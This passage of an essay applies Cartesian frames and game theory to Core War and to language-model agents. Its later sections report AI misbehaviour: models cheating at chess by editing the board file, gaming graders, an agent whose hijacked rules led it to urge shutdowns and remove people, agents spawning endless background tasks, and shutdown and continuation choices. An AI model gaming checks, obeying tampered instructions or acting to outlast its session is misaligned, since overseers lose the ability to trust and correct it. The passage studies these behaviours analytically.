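| **Press** | pressed | pressed |
| **Don't press** | pressed | not pressed |

This player can ensure that the button is pressed, but can't prevent it. In the terms of *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020), "pressed" is *ensurable* for the player but not *controllable*, since control requires both powers. The team has both, so it controls whether the button is pressed.

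Neither frame is more correct than the other. The player is a *subagent* of the team, and the theory has operations for moving between the two frames. One operation combines separate agents into a team. *Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames* (2020) illustrates it with a supervisor that takes over a mining robot and a drilling robot at the same time. Standard game theory has no direct way to express that one player is part of another.

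A single player's table is the same whether there are two players or a thousand, so we can't work out from the players' separate tables who makes up the team. If the worlds also recorded who had pressed, we could reconstruct the team's frame from its members' frames.

Frames can include worlds in which the agent never exists. In an example from *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, an agent chooses whether to carry an umbrella, while the environment chooses between rain, sun and a meteor that strikes before the agent is born. If the meteor strikes, both of the agent's options lead to the same world. The agent therefore doesn't control whether it carries an umbrella, but it can ensure that it carries one if there is no meteor.

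### A frame for the match

A frame fits Core War easily if the agent is a designer. Suppose that designer 1's warrior starts at cell 1 and moves first, and that the environment chooses where an opposing Imp starts:

| | Imp at 2,000 | Imp at 7,000 | Imp at 6,999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Submit Dwarf** | win | draw | loss |
| **Submit Imp** | draw | draw | draw |

The designer can ensure a draw by submitting Imp, but can't ensure a win. The designer also can't rule out a draw, because Dwarf draws in the middle column, and so doesn't control whether there is a draw.

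We can also define a frame inside the core. Let the agent's options be the possible contents of cell 2 just after turn 1,000, and let the worlds be everything that happens from turn 1,003 onwards. If Imp started at cell 6,000, it is still far away, so Dwarf carries on bombing if cell 2 holds the original `ADD` instruction and dies at turn 1,003 if it holds a 0. If Imp started at cell 7,000, it overwrites cell 2 before any process runs it, so every option leads to the same world. The loss of Dwarf's code appears in the frame as a column with identical entries, as the meteor did.

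Nothing in the theory told us to choose cell 2. We could just as validly have drawn a frame around cell 5,000, or around all the even-numbered cells, although nobody would call these agents. To build a frame, we assume that something can choose freely between options, then work out what it could bring about. The frame doesn't test whether that assumption is sensible. Once the simulator has placed the warriors, cell 2 has only one possible content at each turn. If we include only what can actually happen, the frame has a single row and a single column. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* notes that an agent with only one option counts as observing everything, because it trivially fulfils every rule of the form "if this is true, do that". Such an agent controls nothing, and the same is true of Imp, Dwarf and every empty cell in the core, which also count as observing everything.

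For the same reason, a frame can't determine whether Dwarf survived turn 1,003. If we draw the boundary around Dwarf's process, it survived and now runs a different program, but if we draw it around the code, Imp destroyed it. To prefer one answer, we would need to know what makes one boundary better than another, perhaps that the thing inside pursues a goal or helps us predict what happens next. Cartesian frames deliberately leave this out, describing only what an agent could do and not what it wants or will do. Garrabrant and colleagues list probabilities and preferences among the things still to be added.

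## Language-model agents that share weights and a computer

Cartesian frames let us draw a boundary around any part of a world, but the engineers who build language-model agents have already drawn one. A language model alone only continues text. To make it an agent, engineers surround it with ordinary software, the *runtime*, which gives the model text to continue, finds commands in its output and carries them out. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) uses the term *Cartesian cut* for the boundary between the learned model and the runtime, as a description of how the software is built rather than a claim about minds.

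At each turn, the runtime assembles instructions, stored notes and recent messages into one text, the *context* $x_t$. The model contains a huge set of numbers, its *weights* $\theta$, which determine the probability of every possible reply. The runtime draws a reply $a_t$ and runs any command in it. If $s_t$ is the state of everything outside the model, including files and running programs, then

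$$x_t = R(s_t), \qquad a_t \sim p_\theta(\,\cdot \mid x_t), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim P(\,\cdot \mid s_t, a_t),$$

where $R$ is the runtime's rule for building the context. This is a policy and an environment that exchange actions and observations, like the player and the lever machine. In most of the earlier models the separation was a simplifying assumption, but here it describes the machinery. An agent's commands usually can't even reach its weights, which sit on a company's servers.

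This design has benefits, according to *The Cartesian Cut*. Text and code record solutions that people found through long practice, so a model trained on them can break down many tasks without first learning how by trial and error. Developers can also add a tool, log every command or confine the agent to an isolated part of a computer without retraining the model.

The main drawback of these agents is that everything has to pass through text. In a brain, the circuits that predict, choose and control movement exchange signals constantly, but a language model can take account of its tools, memory and permissions only as the runtime describes them. Small changes in how the runtime formats a prompt or stores a memory can therefore change what the agent does. Poor formatting can also hide an ability until a minor fix reveals it.

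Training can also shift some control from the runtime to the model, while the software boundary stays where it was. When developers train a model by reinforcement learning on long tasks with tools, the model learns when to stop, what to save and how to recover from errors, which the runtime's rules used to decide. *The Cartesian Cut* predicts that this shift will continue and warns that outsiders will then have fewer places to check or restrain an agent.

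Drawing the boundary between the weights and the runtime keeps the weights out of the agent's reach, but it supports the formal models' other assumptions less well. The instructions and notes are on the runtime's side, where the agent and others may be able to edit them, and one set of weights can drive thousands of agents at once.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Even models from different companies behave more alike than independent agents would. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs agreed 60 per cent of the time, whereas random errors would have matched a third of the time. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, pairs agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random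 errors.

Models may agree on wrong answers more often than chance without having a common origin, because some wrong answers seem plausible to almost everyone. But Kim and colleagues found that models agreed more if they came from the same company, had the same architecture or were similar in size. After controlling for these factors, they still found that more accurate models agreed more.

In a simulated job market, each firm used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms judged independently, an applicant's chance of getting no interviews would be $0.75^{20}$, or about 0.3 per cent. In the simulation, about 20 per cent of applicants got none. Some of this overlap in rejections is reasonable, since firms should agree about an applicant who doesn't suit the job.

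None of these language models was responding to any other, so a dualistic model can represent the correlation with a lottery over types, as Harsanyi did for firms with similar costs. The modeller would need to know which language models are alike, which is not always public. One model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

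Similarity can also help models coordinate even when they don't reason about it. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) paired 23 models with each other and with themselves, and found more cooperation between models whose internal representations were more alike. In one of its games, a model gives a one-word hint and its partner guesses the secret word. Two models with similar associations will do well at this even if neither considers how alike they are. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calls this baseline similarity *primary* and distinguishes it from *strategic* similarity, which arises when models adjust to a game that rewards being similar.

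### Opponents with the same name

*The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) uses a public goods game to test whether models respond to the idea of facing themselves. In each of 20 rounds, two players receive 10 points each and put any number of them into a common pool. The experimenters multiply the pool by 1.6 and divide it equally between the players.

A contributed point returns only 0.8 to the player who gave it, so a player who treats the other's choice as fixed should contribute nothing. But if the player assumes the other will make the same change with probability $b$, the expected return is $0.8 + 0.8b$, which is more than 1 whenever $b$ exceeds 1/4. A model that reasoned this way should contribute more when told that it is playing against itself.

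The first study paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3, for 100 games under each combination of instructions. The prompt described the opponent either as another AI agent or, falsely, as the model itself. The false description changed average contributions by up to about 4 points, raising some and lowering others. It raised all four models' contributions by 2.0 to 3.3 points when both players were told to maximise their own payoff. It lowered all four models' contributions when both were told to put collective welfare first.

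These effects depended heavily on the wording. In a second study, Long and Teplica rephrased the instructions and stopped reminding the models in every round whom they were playing. No average then changed by more than 1.3 points, and the large increase between selfish players almost disappeared.

Only the third study used real copies, with four instances of one model in each game. Since the players were copies whether or not the prompt said so, any difference came from the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4 with collective instructions gave up to 2.5 points more when the prompt said the other players were copies, as did Qwen3 with selfish instructions, but GPT-4o showed no significant change. Only the first study asked the models for reasons, and they seldom mentioned that they were playing themselves. Long and Teplica therefore showed that a name in the prompt can change behaviour, but not that the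 models reasoned about being copies.

Later experiments provide better evidence of such reasoning. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven models. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy, so their cooperation depended on the expected correlation rather than on shared identity.

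Kundu and colleagues gave models similarity scores before a prisoner's dilemma, then had another model classify the players' written reasoning. At high scores, up to 96 per cent of the reasoning contained an argument like Hofstadter's for superrational cooperation. Concern for the players' joint welfare was mostly absent. GPT 5.4 mini, the model that defected at every score, tended to treat its partner as a separate decision-maker.

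The models were much worse at judging how similar they actually were. Kundu and colleagues computed some similarity scores from how often two models gave the same answers on a very hard exam. These scores were low, and the models defected almost every time. Their average payoff was 1.02, where mutual defection gives 1 and mutual cooperation gives 2. When the models judged their similarity by reading each other's answers and explanations, they gave higher scores and their average payoff rose to 1.62.

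In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) tried to infer models' reasons for cooperating from their choices alone. The models they tested chose between packages of tasks that earned credits for themselves and for a partner, on a simulated platform that shuts down any model that can't pay for its upkeep. In one condition, the prompt added that the scenario would run many times and that success meant a high average number of credits. Under that prompt, a model that expects its copies to choose as it does has a reason to favour them.

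The added text led only Claude Fable 5.1 to value credits for its copies above credits for other models, while GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 became more selfish. Without the text, Claude Fable 5.1 was generous to nearly everyone. Perrault and Wilder caution that current models are very sensitive to framing, so these results may not carry over to other settings. They also found that several changes in GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour hardly appeared in summaries of its reasoning, which is a reason to be careful with evidence from written reasoning.

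Even exact copies don't always make the same move. Long and Teplica's runtime drew replies at random, so two copies that each cooperate with probability 1/2 would match only half the time. But the copies' policies can't vary separately, because retraining the shared model changes both. A dualistic model can still predict correlated moves if it includes uncertainty about the shared weights, as in the example with base models A and B.

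### Winning at chess by other means

A chess player has 20 legal moves in the opening position. An agent that acts by typing commands on a computer can type more than $10^{39}$ different strings of 20 keyboard characters, though nearly all of them do nothing useful.

In early 2025, Palisade Research asked seven models to win against Stockfish, a chess engine much stronger than any of them. TIME reported that OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37 per cent of trials and DeepSeek R1 in 11 per cent, without any hint from the researchers. Only o1-preview succeeded, in 6 per cent of trials. In one of them, it changed the file that recorded the positions of the pieces, and Stockfish resigned. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to cheat only after the researchers prompted them, and o1 and o3-mini didn't try. The rates are approximate because companies change their models without notice.

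A model of this contest as a game of chess predicts that the agent will lose. A stochastic game can represent what happened if its state includes the computer's files and its actions include every possible command. In this larger game, Stockfish's policy stays the same and only the position it receives is false. But the modeller would have to know in advance that the agent could write to the file, that the engine relied on it, and that the engine would resign a hopeless position. The channel between the language model and the runtime stayed fixed throughout, but it carried text in both directions, so it would be a mistake to assume that only chess moves could pass through it.

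Other models behaved the same way. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) also lists o3 among the models that edited files in Palisade's experiment. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner gave newer models eight tasks in which a model could score well by doing something unintended. Every model did so at least sometimes in most of the tasks. In four pairs of models, the version with reinforcement learning for reasoning did so 32 to 170 per cent more often than the version without.

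But most of these tasks don't test the assumption of fixed channels. A model that picks a wrong multiple-choice answer because the grader scores it higher is still using a listed action. The closest parallel to the chess experiment was a task with one empty input file. Claude Sonnet 3.7 opened the grading program, saw that it checked only the format, and submitted a summary of an article that didn't exist.

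The chess experiment also shows how the outside world can affect an agent's thinking. DeepSeek R1 became so popular during the study that its service was unstable, and the researchers couldn't give it as much time to think as they gave o1-preview. They believe they therefore underestimated how often it could succeed. A dualistic model could include a variable time limit in its state, but the modeller would have to predict how many other people would be using the same service.

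### Instructions that others can change

The runtime's files matter even more when an agent runs for weeks. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six agents with email accounts and access to a chat service. Four ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine and text files with its personality, memories and operating instructions. The runtime put the main files into the context at every turn, and the agent could edit all of them. For two weeks, twenty researchers gave the agents tasks and tried to make them fail.

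In one case, an outsider gained the ability to edit rules that an agent called Ash had agreed to follow. Ash then tried to persuade other agents to shut down and removed several people from the chat server. It also shared the rules with another agent without being asked.

Ash's weights never changed, so whether its policy changed depends on whether the policy includes the instruction files. If it does, someone rewrote the policy. If the policy is only $p_\theta$, the new rules were an unusual observation, to which $p_\theta$ already assigned a response. Unlike with the reprogrammed warehouse robot, we don't need an override variable, because the new text affected Ash only when the same model read it. We would need one if the owner moved Ash to a different model.

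The narrower boundary makes a dualistic model possible, but it changes what the agent is. A standard policy depends on everything the agent has done and seen, whereas Ash's next action depended on what the runtime had put in the context. If someone deletes a note, the agent may act as though the event it recorded never happened. The modeller therefore has to treat each context as a complete new observation and assume that the language model remembers nothing else. This requires knowing which files the runtime reads, who can edit them, when the runtime shortens old conversations, and how the language model will respond to rules that nobody has written yet.

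With this boundary, Doug and Mira, the two agents that ran on Claude Opus 4.6, have the same policy, although they had different abilities. Doug had learned, with human help, to download research papers, and the researchers asked it to teach Mira. Doug's first instructions failed because Mira's machine had no browser and the website blocked its requests. After Mira reported the problems, Doug suggested another address, which worked, and sent a script for setting up a browser. A stochastic game with messages can easily represent this lesson, provided the modeller knows how the two machines differ.

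### One agent or several

The number of agents was harder to establish. In another test, Shapira and colleagues had Ash contact an agent called Flux. Flux saw its own chat messages, labelled with its user ID, and took them for messages from a second copy of itself. It then published its source code to compare with the supposed copy's, and sorted out the confusion after about six minutes. A perfect match should convince one of Meulemans and colleagues' Bayesian agents that it has met a copy. An interactive POMDP could represent Flux's false belief only if the modeller had included a copy of Flux among the agents that Flux might be facing.

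An agent can also disappear. Before these tests, two agents had exchanged so many messages that their owner thought they were stuck in a loop and took Flux down, but a person had been prompting them every few messages. A stochastic game could model this the same way as the disabled warehouse robot, but the owner would have to be a player too, and the modeller would need to know what would alarm him.

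It is less clear how to model processes that the agents start themselves. When a researcher asked Ash to monitor a file, it started two background programs with no condition for stopping. These programs follow fixed rules, so they can be part of the transition rule. In another test, Ash and Flux had instructions to answer each other's messages, and they kept replying for at least nine days, using about 60,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write). Flux also scheduled a task to check for new messages indefinitely. Such tasks can run in their own session, with the same weights and files as the main conversation but a different context.

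Separate sessions of the same agent can behave like separate agents. In one channel, Ash recognised that someone was impersonating its owner and refused to cooperate. In a new private channel, with no record of this in its context, it accepted the same impostor and followed instructions to wipe its memory. A modeller could count every session as a player, but the number of players would then depend on what agents and users do. Because computing budgets are finite, the modeller could in principle fix the number by listing all possible sessions in advance and treating each as idle until something starts it.

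According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had set to work independently found each other on a message board, and one that was running out of computing budget handed its work to a successor. A modeller could describe the successor as a new player or as the first agent with a larger budget. The choice affects whose payoff the first agent was pursuing when it handed over its work.

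Language models don't treat this question consistently either. In Perrault and Wilder's experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol usually accepted its own shutdown if its "continuation" would receive 10,000 extra credits, but almost never did so for a "fork". The prompts' descriptions of the other model differed only in that word, and both said it had a duplicate of the entire context up to that point.
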